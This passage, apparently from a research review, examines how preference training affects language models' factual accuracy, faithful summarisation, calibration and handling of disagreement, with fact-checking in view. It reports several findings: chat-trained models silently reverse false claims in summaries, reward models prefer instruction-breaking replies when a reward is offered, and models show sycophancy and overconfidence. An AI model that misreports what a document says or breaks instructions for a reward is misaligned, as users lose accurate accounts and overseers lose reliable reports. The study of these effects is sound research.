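In a second experiment, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on answers from a Reddit forum for engineers and tested them on a cooking forum. The Llama base model won on 61% of the cooking questions before preference training, and on 58–62% after training on engineering answers, depending on the method. Win rates were similar on the two forums, but this is weak evidence of transfer because the training produced little improvement that could carry over.

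A style of explanation did carry over. One cook asked whether vegetables placed under a roasting turkey add flavour to it. The DPO-trained model mentioned flavour only in passing and went on to dripping fat, smoke and the risk of an oven fire. The automated judge often rated such answers helpful, but Karouzos and colleagues warn that the judge may give too much credit for structure and confidence. A fact-check written this way might also score well without being accurate.

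Both experiments tested tasks that are very different from fact-checking. A good news summary has to match the article, but writing one doesn't require finding out whether the article is right, as fact-checking does.

### Factual accuracy after training for helpfulness and safety

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, came closer because they trained models for good conduct and scored factual accuracy separately. They started with a version of Llama 7B that had already been through SFT and applied each method to about 20,000 preference examples, roughly half general requests and half choices between safe and unsafe replies. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged whether each answer was at least as accurate as a reference answer. The table gives the percentage that passed when the models were set to answer with little randomness.

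| Training | Requests like those in training | Requests from other collections | Multi-step requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 76% | 62% | 76% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 80% | 64% | 77% |
| SFT, then DPO | 78% | 63% | 83% |
| SFT, then KTO | 78% | 66% | 84% |

Preference training improved accuracy by 1 to 4 points on requests from other collections and by up to 8 points on multi-step requests. It did little to reduce the drop in accuracy on unfamiliar material, since every version in the table lost 12 to 16 points between the first column and the second. The study gives two conflicting sets of scores for PPO, which place it either below SFT on both kinds of new request or about level with KTO. In a further test, a separate program checked summaries of Reddit posts for unsupported statements, and SFT and all four preference-training methods each scored 83%.

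Some of the gains may come from longer answers, because Janiak and colleagues defined factuality as both accuracy and completeness, and DPO and KTO made the model wordier. The judge rated DPO's answers at least as concise as the reference on 32% of the requests from other collections, compared with 53% for SFT. The judge's factuality ratings also differed from those of human annotators in 22% of cases, so a difference of one or two points is hard to interpret.

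Janiak and colleagues conclude that models trained with DPO and KTO keep their factual accuracy best on unfamiliar requests, but the results for a second model, Qwen2, don't support this. The SFT version of Qwen2 had the best result of any method by the study's own measure of robustness, with its factuality score rising by 13 points on requests from other collections and by 32 on multi-step requests.

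The same training had a much larger effect on safety than on factuality. On harmful requests from a collection not used in training, the SFT model answered 91% of those it should have refused. DPO reduced this to 3%, and PPO to under 1%. Some difference was to be expected because the SFT model had seen no safety examples, but the contrast with factuality is still informative. Training had rewarded refusal, which the new harmful requests also called for, while accuracy had at most a small part in the rewards.

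This is still an indirect test of fact-checking, because it measures the accuracy of a model's own answers. One test question was how long it would take to paint a 12-by-12-foot room. A fact-checker has to interpret someone else's claim and place it on a rating scale, and training could improve a model's own answers without improving either skill.

### What reward models learn to prefer

If a reward model learned from ordinary comparisons to recognise truth in general, conduct training might improve fact-checks too. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) examined how far such learning carries over by training reward models on one kind of request, usually with about 650 examples, and testing them on another, in 69 combinations. Each test item has a better and a worse answer, so random guessing is right 50% of the time.

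In some experiments, preference training carried over well to new tasks. For example, a reward model built on Llama 30B and trained only to judge Python programs picked the better answer to questions about US history 84% of the time.

The same training helped much less on TruthfulQA, a test whose wrong answers are common misconceptions. The reward model trained on Python got 59%. Training on TruthfulQA itself gave 94%, which suggests that the model had most of the knowledge it needed, although it may also have picked up clues from how the items were written. Training on a mixture of general requests and exam questions, which is more like ordinary chat data, gave about 64%.

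Clymer and colleagues compared the reward models with a simple rule that picks the answer to which the base model assigns the higher probability. This rule gets only 41% on TruthfulQA, because popular errors are common in the text that base models learn from. Training therefore helped, but it achieved less than half of the possible improvement. Over all the tests, the Llama 30B reward models made the same choice as the rule on 70% of items and the correct choice on 66%, so their choices indicated which answer looked like internet text slightly better than which answer was right. They also often preferred replies that broke an instruction when the request mentioned a $100 reward for breaking it.

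The researchers don't know why the reward models prefer familiar text. They tested whether the models had learned this preference from training data in which better answers also tended to be more probable, and found only weak support for that explanation. The preference would matter most for false claims that circulate more widely than their corrections. It would help when the true version of a claim is also the common one.

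Transfer could also be erratic. On one test of sycophancy, a reward model trained on general requests and exam questions scored about 42%, worse than guessing, while one trained on abstract pattern puzzles scored 94%, even though such puzzles seem unrelated to sycophancy. When the researchers replaced just 6 of the 650 general training examples with items from the sycophancy test, accuracy rose dramatically. A preference for short answers was harder to correct. Reward models learned it from data in which the better answer was always shorter, and they kept it even when 10% of the examples contradicted that pattern.

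A developer who adds a few fact-checks to a large set of chat comparisons might therefore change a model's verdicts considerably. We usually can't see the preference data behind commercial assistants, so we can't rule out that an assistant's skill at fact-checking comes from a small amount of direct training on that task, in which case it would be little evidence of the effects of conduct training.

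The reward models were often both wrong and overconfident. On 15 selected difficult combinations, their confidence differed from their accuracy by about 37 percentage points (a root-mean-square average, which gives extra weight to large differences). This is a serious weakness for judging contested claims, where a model's confidence should be low when the verdict is doubtful.

Most GENIES items pair a clearly good answer with a clearly bad one, so they don't resemble the choice between "half true" and "mostly false". The closest test to a contested label uses comments from a Reddit forum where people try to change each other's minds. The model must predict which of two comments received more upvotes. A student who checked a sample agreed with the recorded answer on only 14 of 23 items, and a reward model trained on mathematics did little better than chance on this test. Upvotes measure popularity,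 so the test is closer to predicting an audience's reaction than to checking a fact.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization*, used the reward implied by DPO's formula to pick the preferred answer in new pairs. This implied reward fitted the training comparisons about as well as an ordinary reward model. In five out-of-distribution settings, however, it was less accurate than the ordinary model, by 3% on average and 7% at worst.

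This fits DPO's weak transfer from Reddit to news on Llama, though the difference seems too small to explain it fully. "Accuracy" here means agreement with raters. If the raters misjudge some claims, a reward model that generalises better would only apply their mistake more consistently.

### A preference that spread beyond the assistant's replies

Training a model how to behave might affect its judgement even where behaviour is irrelevant. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this with a coin-flip method that came from work at Anthropic. In a typical test item, a user writes that a coin will decide which of two tasks to request, with heads for a harmless task and tails for a harmful one. The text stops just before the user types the result, and the model predicts the next word.

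Nothing in the message favours either side of the coin, so a neutral predictor should give each a probability of 50%. The missing word is also part of the user's message, whereas standard chat training covers only the assistant's replies. Nguyen paired each of ten harmless tasks with each of ten harmful ones, then swapped the order of the tasks and which side of the coin stood for each. Across the resulting 400 items, a general bias towards the word "heads" or the first task would cancel out.

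Base models gave the outcome that led to the harmless task a probability close to 50%, but most of the chat models made from them leaned towards it. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B gave that outcome an average probability of 83%, and Llama 3.1 8B gave it 54%. Within a family of models, larger models usually leaned more strongly, although one small Gemma model from Google leaned slightly the other way.

The Allen Institute publishes copies of its OLMo models from each stage of training, so Nguyen could look for the stage where the lean appears. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, a chat model, the lean was absent from the base model and after SFT, then rose sharply at the DPO stage. The final stage, RLVR, left it unchanged when Nguyen presented the message as plain text and increased it when the message was in the model's usual chat format. OLMo 3 32B Think, which the institute trained to reason at length, went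 through the same sequence of stages, but its lean stayed near the base model's level throughout.

The chat model's preference pairs ranked replies in conversation, while the reasoning model's pairs compared a strong model's work on reasoning problems with a weak model's. Nguyen's results are therefore consistent with the idea that preference training on conduct creates the lean, and that DPO alone does not. They don't prove it, because Nguyen compared two finished models that may differ in relevant ways besides their DPO data. A stronger test would start from one SFT model and change only the preference pairs.

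Another explanation is that chat training teaches a model what users typically ask for, which is mostly harmless things. Nguyen replies that safety training contains many harmful requests, which should push predictions the other way. This reply is incomplete, since ordinary helpfulness data consist largely of harmless requests. Stronger evidence comes from Nguyen's tests of chat models after further training on replies that gave bad advice, such as recommending risky investments. The users' messages in that training were ordinary and harmless, yet the lean toward harmless outcomes weakened. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on risky financial advice reversed the lean, and the harmless outcome's probability fell to about 42%. The users' messages can't easily account for this, but the change in the assistant's behaviour can.

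The coin flip resembles fact-checking in that the model has to assign probabilities to two possible answers, and we know what the probabilities should be. Conduct training seems to have made the model's probabilities less accurate. If something similar happened with claims, a model might assign too high a probability to a reassuring statement, such as "this food additive is safe", and too low a probability to an equally well-supported warning.

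Coin flips can't show how large such an effect would be. The coin message contains no evidence about the result, so even a weak preference can tip the prediction, while good evidence about a food additive might overwhelm that preference. The lean also concerned harmful *tasks*, such as buying goods by fraud, and many political claims have no harmless side. Researchers could adapt Nguyen's method to claims by pairing a reassuring claim with an alarming one that has equally strong evidence, then comparing OLMo's verdicts on such pairs at each stage of its training.

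### Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers

Experiments on problems with checkable answers have encouraged the view that reinforcement learning teaches general skills while SFT teaches imitation. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning improved the model's play under the new rule, and SFT made it worse. Chu and colleagues still found SFT useful before reinforcement learning, because it taught the model to produce answers in a stable format.

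Kirk and colleagues' results and the Llama results for news summaries also suggest that RLHF can carry over to new tasks. The OLMo results are a reason for caution about expecting the same for fact-checking, and the card game differs from conduct training in important ways.

In the card game, a program rewards the model only when the sum comes to 24, whereas the reward in conduct training estimates what raters would like. An algorithm that generalises well will carry whatever the reward favours over to new tasks, including fluent answers over honest admissions of ignorance, as in Anthropic's example about presidential electors. If the reward favours a confident tone, better generalisation could make the model overconfident on news claims as well as in conversation.

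The card game also changes only one rule in a task the model has practised, and the move from Reddit posts to news articles is comparable. A model trained for polite conversation faces an entirely different task when it rates news websites.

People also agree more on what counts as success in arithmetic than in fact-checking. A model loses nothing by giving the same correct answer to an arithmetic problem every time. But a verdict on the governor's job figures can match the fact-checkers' verdict without showing how residents are split. If reinforcement learning makes verdicts as uniform as it made the summaries in Kirk and colleagues' experiments, it could improve agreement with experts while hiding public disagreement.

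Reinforcement learning on a fact-checking organisation's stored verdicts might well generalise to new claims better than SFT on the same archive. But it would still train the model directly on fact-checking, so we couldn't infer from its success whether training for politeness and helpfulness had contributed anything.

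## Models compared before and after preference training on true and false claims

Researchers can test for an effect on fact-checking more directly by giving a model the same true and false claims at successive stages of its training. The studies closest to this design took their claims from trivia questions, common misconceptions and documents written for the experiment. None used claims rated by professional fact-checkers. Most of the claims have a settled answer, so the results apply more to plain facts than to middle verdicts such as "half true".

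### Conduct data and common misconceptions

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four small base models on about 100,000 comparisons from the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Three were open research models from the Pythia family, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, and the fourth was the original Llama 7B. The researchers first put each model through SFT on the preferred replies, then trained one copy with PPO and another with DPO.

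At each stage, the models answered TruthfulQA's 817 multiple-choice questions, which have four or five options each. Accuracy fell by 25% on average across the four models and both algorithms. This is a relative figure, so a drop from 40% to 30% correct would count as 25%. Random guessing scores between 20% and 25% on this test, and models this small may have scored little better than that to begin with.

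Most of the loss came from SFT, and learning from the comparisons did less damage. During SFT, the models imitated replies written by an earlier language model. The crowdworkers who preferred those replies had done little fact-checking, so some were probably wrong. Using accurate examples for SFT might avoid most of the loss, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

They also showed the models 1,152 statements that stereotyped a group of people and asked whether the models agreed. The share of "yes" answers rose from under 40% to over 80%, again mostly at the SFT stage. In a test of ethics, the models read 983 short descriptions of wrongdoing and decided whether each action was immoral. Their error rate fell from 57% to about 40%.

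Li and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training made the models sycophantic, which would explain the stereotype result, and they see the ethics result as a success of conduct training. But a greater tendency to answer "yes" could explain both results, because "yes" was always the bad answer in the stereotype test and always the right answer in the ethics test. The same tendency would make a model look good at confirming true claims and bad at rejecting false ones, so a fact-checking test needs many claims of each kind. This tendency can't explain the lower TruthfulQA scores, because the models chose between several answers in that test.

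### False information in the user's message

Han, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, tested what happens when a user pastes in an article or post that is wrong and asks a question about it. They compared the base versions of four open models with the released chat versions. The chat versions had gone through every later stage of training, so we can't separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning.

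Each question came with a paragraph arguing for a wrong answer. One question asked which state was the first in the United States. The answer is Delaware, but the paragraph argued that it was Virginia because English colonists founded Jamestown there in 1607. The researchers first asked each model the questions without the paragraphs and kept the ones it answered correctly. They then added the paragraphs and counted how often the model switched to the wrong answer.

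This table shows the switching rate for base and chat versions when the paragraph came from the user. Natural Questions contains factual questions that people typed into a search engine, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions.

| Model | Natural Questions | BoolQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 52% → 77% | 73% → 86% | 37% → 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% → 92% | 67% → 91% | 31% → 59% |
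| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69% → 85% | 66% → 86% | 29% → 42% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% → 84% | 79% → 90% | 34% → 57% |

The chat versions gave up correct answers more often in every case, by 11 to 40 percentage points.

The paragraph's apparent author also affected how easily the models were misled. The base models were most easily misled when the paragraph appeared in the assistant's part of the conversation. After the later training, three of the four were more easily misled when it came from the user. The shift was clearest in Llama 3 8B, whose switching rate on Natural Questions rose from 52% to 77% for paragraphs from the user but fell from 66% to 47% for paragraphs from the assistant.

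The chat models were also less sensitive to the kind of argument. Han and colleagues mainly reported results for logical arguments, but also tested paragraphs that appealed to credibility or emotion. On Natural Questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B switched on 53% of questions after a logical argument, 61% after an appeal to credibility and 39% after an emotional appeal. The chat version's rates were all between 92% and 94%. The differences also shrank in the other three models, though by much less in Qwen. Rates this close to 100% leave little room for differences, but the pattern is a concern for credibility rating, which requires giving less weight to poor arguments.

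However, these figures exaggerate how easily false documents mislead the chat models. Han and colleagues told the models to choose the correct answer "based on the document", and a model that follows instructions well might do this even if it could detect that the document was wrong. In another test, they told the models to use their own knowledge if the document seemed incorrect. On Natural Questions, this cut the switching rate by 69% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and by 20% for the smaller GPT-4o mini, but hardly changed the rates of the four open models.

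GPT-4o had apparently been mostly following the original instruction. The open models may have accepted the false paragraphs as true, or may have been bad at following the new instruction. The base and chat versions were also scored on slightly different sets of questions, because each set included only questions that version had answered correctly without the paragraph.

### Asking what a document claims and asking whether it is true

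The most detailed comparison of training stages tested whether models report a document accurately even when its central claim is false. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differ only in their central claim, which is true in one and false in the other. For example, one version concludes that infants should sleep on their backs to reduce the risk of sudden death, and the other that they should sleep on their stomachs. The documents average 264 words and present the claim as the finding of a large study by several institutions, so nothing in the style suggests that it is false.

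The researchers call a document "confirming" if they expect models to agree with its claim and "opposing" if they expect models to disagree. They asked 22 models, including versions from different stages of training, to summarise each document in one sentence. Another language model then judged whether each summary kept the claim intact. On a sample of 100 summaries, its judgements of whether the summary was faithful all matched the majority view of five human annotators.

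Their main measure, the FaithGap, is the difference between two percentages:

FaithGap = (confirming documents summarised faithfully) − (opposing documents summarised faithfully)

After SFT, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 faithfully summarised 97.1% of the confirming documents and 92.9% of the opposing ones, a FaithGap of 4.2 percentage points. After DPO, the figures were 96.7% and 65.5%, a gap of 31.2 points. The model could still summarise accurately, but it was much less likely to do so when the claim was false.

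Some of the model's unfaithful summaries softened the claim or called it false, but most reversed it without telling the reader, which Zahraei and colleagues call silent inversion. Silent inversions rose from 2.8% of its summaries of opposing documents after SFT to 23.9% after DPO. In an example from GPT-4o, the document concluded that same-sex parents raise psychologically damaged children, but the summary said an international study had found "no evidence" of harm.

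Whether such an answer is wrong depends on the question. If a parent asks whether babies should sleep on their stomachs, the model should say no, whatever the document concludes. If a researcher asks what the document concludes, "babies should sleep on their backs" is a false answer, even though it is good advice. The best reply might give the document's conclusion and separately warn that it contradicts medical evidence. The study counts such a reply as faithful.

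A large FaithGap therefore doesn't mean that a model is bad at fact-checking. It could even accompany better fact-checking, since a model has to identify a claim as false before it can correct it. Zahraei and colleagues didn't ask their models whether the claims were true, so we don't know how DPO affected their judgement.

The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B mostly repeated what it was given, which counted as a failure in one study and a success in another. In Han and colleagues' experiment, it accepted the false paragraph on 92% of the Natural Questions items, which made it one of the most susceptible models. In the document test, it faithfully summarised 90% of the opposing documents, which made it one of the best.

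The word "summarise" may also leave it unclear whether models are allowed to correct errors. When Zahraei and colleagues told models to report only the document's content without adding their own judgement, GPT-4o's rate of faithful summaries of opposing documents rose from 79% to 96%, but the rate for the final version of Tülu 3 8B fell from 73% to 68%. Google's Gemma 3 12B also did worse, largely because the instruction stopped it from adding disclaimers. Before, it had often summarised documents about stereotypes by reporting the claim and adding a separate note of disagreement. With the instruction, its rate of faithful summaries of these documents fell from 87% to 61%.

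### How the gap changes between training stages

The FaithGap for summaries grew between SFT and DPO in all four models that the researchers had from each stage of training, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the task. Zahraei and colleagues repeated the test with four other tasks: reasoning step by step before summarising, answering a question about the study's conclusion, deciding whether the document supported or contradicted a claim, and copying out the conclusion. The table shows the gap in percentage points after SFT and after DPO.

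| Task | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B | OLMo 3 7B | OLMo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | 6.3 → 26.1 | 4.2 → 31.2 | 5.0 → 11.3 | 12.3 → 24.7 |
| Reason, then summarise | 19.1 → 21.6 | 15.3 → 26.1 | 9.0 → 15.1 | 17.2 → 25.8 |
| Answer a question | 26.3 → 23.2 | 13.0 → 35.1 | 3.6 → 6.9 | 3.8 → 14.8 |
| Support or contradict | 28.2 → 31.4 | 34.1 → 37.5 | 1.4 → 5.8 | 3.7 → 22.8 |
| Copy the conclusion | 1.2 → 12.1 | 1.0 → 2.5 | 6.7 → 3.8 | 6.3 → 5.7 |

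The sevenfold increase for Tülu 3 70B applies only to plain summaries. When the same model had to say whether a document supported or contradicted a claim, the gap was already 34 points after SFT, and DPO added about 3. The 8B version shows the same pattern. So preference training can't have created the whole problem in the Tülu models, although it made them much more likely to misreport documents in plain summaries.

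The final stage, RLVR, barely changed the gap for summaries in Tülu 3 70B and OLMo 3 7B. It reduced the gap by about 3 points in Tülu 3 8B and 4 points in OLMo 3 32B. Its rewards don't depend on reporting a document accurately, so there was no strong reason to expect it to close the gap.

Zahraei and colleagues compared OLMo 3 7B's base model with later stages of training using a different measure from the FaithGap, which they didn't calculate for any base model. They collected faithful and unfaithful summaries of the same documents from the finished model, then calculated how much the document raised the probability of each summary at every stage of training. For dangerous and prejudiced claims, the model favoured faithful summaries less often by the end of training than at the start, and the preference dipped sharply at the DPO stage. For factual errors and contested topics, it favoured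 them more often by the end.

Deciding whether a document supports a claim resembles a step in automated fact-checking, where a system may search for evidence and then ask a language model whether each document supports or contradicts the claim. Suppose the claim is that a vaccine causes autism, and the search finds a flawed study that concludes it does. If the model labels the study as contradicting the claim, the final verdict may still be right, but the system has misrepresented its evidence. Readers of the fact-check wouldn't learn that the study exists and needs rebutting.

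The problem could be more serious for rating news outlets, because the rater needs to know which falsehoods an outlet has published. If the model corrects a false article while summarizing it, the outlet will look more reliable than it is. Someone who used such summaries to assess hundreds of articles might miss the worst ones.

Testing on artificial studies probably exaggerates this risk. Zahraei and colleagues also gave seven finished chat models 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation. When asked for a plain summary, the models misreported between 37% and 46% of the posts, usually by softening the claim. Silent inversion occurred in only 2 of 4,592 responses, counting both plain summaries and summaries written after reasoning. The posts were short and informal, and their claims were less forceful than those in the artificial studies. False news stories written like scientific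 reports would be closer to the artificial studies.

### The small gap on contested topics

The FaithGap varied greatly by subject. Zahraei and colleagues sorted their documents into three groups. The largest, with 386 pairs, covered health and science misinformation and social stereotypes. Another 248 pairs contained errors of fact or mathematics, and the remaining 306 concerned disputed questions of politics, history, morality and science. For plain summaries by Tülu 3 70B, DPO raised the gap from 8 to 63 points for misinformation and stereotypes and from 6 to 21 points for facts and mathematics. On disputed questions, the gap stayed at about −1 point.

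The gap on disputed questions was within 5 points of zero for all 22 models. The researchers attribute this to models overriding a document only when they are confident that its claim is false. On a question such as whether there are other universes, a model is not confident in either answer, so it reports whichever one the document gives.

This is encouraging for contested labels. In the two pairs of political claims that the paper prints, models were supposed to agree with the more liberal version. For example, one document concludes that immigration has little effect on the wages of native-born workers, while its partner concludes that immigration lowers those wages. If the other political pairs follow this pattern, a gap near zero means the models reported liberal and conservative claims about equally well.

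But the group also includes claims about questions that historians consider settled, such as the claim that the Armenian genocide is an exaggeration. Models' training data presumably contains strong evidence against this claim, so if the explanation based on confidence is right, there should be a gap here. The paper doesn't report the FaithGap for individual topics in the group, and the average could hide a few large gaps.

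Accurate reporting also doesn't guarantee an even-handed verdict. A model could summarise both immigration documents faithfully but always side with the same party when asked which is right. And fact-checkers deal with many claims that fall between the groups in this study. The governor's claim about his tax cut, for example, is political but has a factual answer that a model might be fairly confident about. We can't tell from the results whether the model would treat such a claim like a disputed question or like a factual error.

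### Safety data, reward scores and the choice of preference pairs

Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data taught the models to put avoiding the repetition of harmful claims above almost everything else. If faithful summaries of such claims are the rejected responses in the preference pairs, a model will learn that repeating a harmful claim is a much worse error than misreporting it. It might then treat false but harmless claims the same way.

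To test the role of safety training, the researchers trained their own models from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the data and methods used for Tülu 3. They trained a second set of models after removing examples in which the assistant refused, warned, moralised or steered the user away from harm. They replaced these with repeats of other examples to keep the amount of training the same. The table gives the gap in percentage points for each group of documents.

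| Training | Misinformation and stereotypes | Facts and mathematics | Disputed questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| SFT, no safety data | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| DPO, no safety data | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data had a large effect on conduct, with the score on a set of safety tests dropping from 80 to 48 after DPO. Yet the overall FaithGap fell by less than 2 points. It fell by 7.5 points on misinformation and stereotypes and rose by about 4 on facts and mathematics.

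Zahraei and colleagues call safety training a primary driver of the problem on safety topics. But in their own results, removing the safety data eliminated less than a fifth of the gap on those topics after DPO, which suggests a smaller role. The filter kept examples in which the assistant corrected a fact without moralising, and these may have taught the models to correct documents too. Training a model to be helpful and accurate in conversation could also lead it to correct false claims even when the user only wants to know what a document contains.

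The runs also give a better estimate of each stage's contribution than the released models do, because the researchers controlled the training. With all the data, SFT produced a gap of 9.7 points and DPO added 12.1, so SFT accounted for nearly half of the final gap for summaries.

The researchers next examined what the training rewarded by using the reward model released with Tülu 3 to score a faithful and an unfaithful response to each document. Both responses followed fixed templates to keep their length and fluency similar. DPO doesn't use a reward model, so this is only an indirect measure of the preferences in the data. The reward model scored the faithful response higher in 97% of pairs on disputed questions and 79% of pairs on misinformation and stereotypes. The average difference in score was about a quarter as large for misinformation and stereotypes as for disputed questions.

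This seems to fit the FaithGap, which is also largest for misinformation and stereotypes, but the two don't match in narrower categories. The reward model preferred faithful reports of stereotypes in about 86% of pairs, but faithful reports of simple factual errors, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth, in only 23%. If these preferences determined the models' behaviour, we would expect the models to report stereotypes more faithfully than factual errors. The final version of Tülu 3 8B did the reverse, faithfully summarising 50% of the opposing documents on stereotypes and 67% of those with simple factual errors.

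The result also depends on the responses being compared. When Zahraei and colleagues used real model outputs instead of templates, the reward model slightly preferred the unfaithful ones on misinformation and stereotypes, although the difference could be due to chance. They think this happened because the real corrections were fluent and well structured.

In the most direct test, the researchers started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and repeated the DPO stage with different preference pairs. In each of the 1,119 pairs, the preferred response was a faithful summary of an opposing document and the rejected one was unfaithful. This model had a FaithGap of 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the ordinary DPO version under the same conditions. It faithfully summarised 87% of the opposing documents, up from 74%.

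Training on the new pairs halved the gap relative to ordinary DPO, but the SFT model's gap was only 6.3 points before either version of DPO. The SFT model also summarised 88% of the opposing documents faithfully, slightly more than the retrained model. So the new pairs avoided most of the harm from ordinary preference training but didn't improve on the SFT model. The researchers didn't test the retrained model's safety or general ability, so we don't know what it lost by missing the usual preference training.

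The experiment shows that the same algorithm can have very different effects with different data. Zahraei and colleagues so warn against blaming DPO, because another algorithm might produce the same gap if it learned from the same preferences. To separate the effects of the algorithm from those of the data, researchers would need to train copies of one SFT model with several algorithms on identical data. If they asked each copy both what a document concludes and whether the conclusion is true, they could also learn whether preference training changes a model's judgement of claims or only its willingness to repeat them.

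## Experiments on tasks where people disagree about the right label

Most of the claims in the before-and-after tests had one right answer. When people disagree about a label, a model can pick the most common answer every time and still give a false picture of what people think. Researchers therefore compare the percentage the model gives each answer with the percentage of people who chose it. The experiments used survey questions, judgements of hate speech and emotion, and short inference exercises, each answered by many people. None used fact-checks or ratings of news outlets.

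### Comparing two sets of percentages

Suppose residents split 60 to 40 on each of ten claims, with "true" ahead on some and "false" ahead on the others. A model that always gives 100% to the majority label agrees with the majority on all ten. But if we measure its error as we did for the governor's tax cut, by adding up the gaps between its percentages and the residents' and halving the total, it is off by 40 points on every claim. A model that answers 50/50 on every claim, regardless of its content, is off by only 10.

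Statisticians call this measure total variation distance. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, turned it into a score:

Score = 100 × (1 − model's distance / distance of an even guess)

A perfect match scores 100 and an even guess scores 0. The model that always backs the majority scores 100 × (1 − 40/10), or −300. (Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance of an even guess over a whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people split exactly evenly. It makes no difference here.)

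The distance doesn't measure how well a model identifies the most contested claims. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 33% of people choose a label for one item and 40% choose it for another, so the second item is more contested. Predictions of 40% and 33% are off by 7 points each and put the items in the wrong order, while predictions of 15% and 40% are off by 9 points on average but put them in the right order.

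Ni and colleagues therefore also calculate the correlation between the model's predicted variance and the variance of the human labels. If a share p of people answer yes on a yes-or-no label, the variance is p(1 − p), which is highest at an even split. Shares of 20% and 80% have the same variance, so this measure doesn't show which side is ahead and works best alongside the distance.

Another common measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, compares each set of percentages with the average of the two. It ranges from 0, when the two sets are identical, to 1, when they have no label in common. On the ten claims, it is about 0.24 for the model that always backs the majority and 0.01 for the even guess. The organisers of a regular competition in predicting disagreement switched entirely to measures of this general kind in its third edition (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025).

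### Base models and chat models

Hu and colleagues asked 45 models to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets, including moral dilemmas, economic games and political surveys. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41 out of 100, and ten models scored below zero. These models are old, but the comparison between base and chat versions is still useful. The training that turns a base model into a chat model raised scores on questions where people mostly agreed and lowered them where people were divided.

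Hu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. Chat models are better at following the request to predict a group's answers, but they concentrate their predictions on too few of the options, much as the theory of preference training suggests. Which effect is stronger depends on model size. The base version of the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 32B scored 16 and its DPO version scored 20, whereas the 7B chat model scored −21, below its base version.

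Hu and colleagues measured the probability that base models gave to each option, but asked chat models to state their percentages in words, because chat models do much better that way. The gap between base and chat versions therefore reflects both the training and how the percentages were obtained.

Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, measured probabilities for both kinds of model. They studied what they call in-context steerability, the ability to change predictions in response to new information in the prompt, even when it conflicts with what the model would otherwise expect. For example, a model might see how one person answered 20 survey questions and then predict that person's next answer. By contrast, showing a model a few solved arithmetic problems only brings out a skill it already has. In fact-checking, steerability would help a model learn how one newsroom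 uses "half true" from a list of the newsroom's past verdicts.

The researchers compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. The chat version was significantly less accurate in 35 of 76 comparisons on steerability tasks and significantly more accurate in only 7. Two of those 7 involved predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, which is close to what preference training teaches. On general tests of ability with the same kind of prompt, the chat versions did better in 8 of 24 comparisons and worse in 2. Chat training therefore seems to have weakened steerability while leaving most other skills intact or improved.

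Sorensen and colleagues suggest that chat training may give models tendencies too strong for a few examples to override, or that the training relies too heavily on tasks with a single right answer. They didn't test either explanation. They compared finished chat models with base models, so preference training is only one possible cause.

### Calibration after chat training

Sorensen and colleagues measured calibration using the expected calibration error. They sorted predictions into ten bands by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more predictions.

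The table gives this error, in percentage points, for predictions of individuals' answers to the World Values Survey. It also gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' percentages and the public's on GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions. Lower is better in every column. "Spectrum" is the researchers' own training method.

| Model | Error: base | Error: chat | Error: Spectrum | Divergence: base | Divergence: chat | Divergence: Spectrum |
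|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.5 | 22.3 | 0.6 | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.0 | 19.1 | 1.7 | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

On all five datasets, the chat versions of Gemma and Qwen were worse calibrated than their base versions. Llama's chat version was better calibrated than its base version on four of the five, so chat training doesn't always worsen calibration. The chat versions were more consistently worse at matching the spread of answers, where they did worse than the base versions in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama's prediction of random draws from an urn, which doesn't involve opinion.

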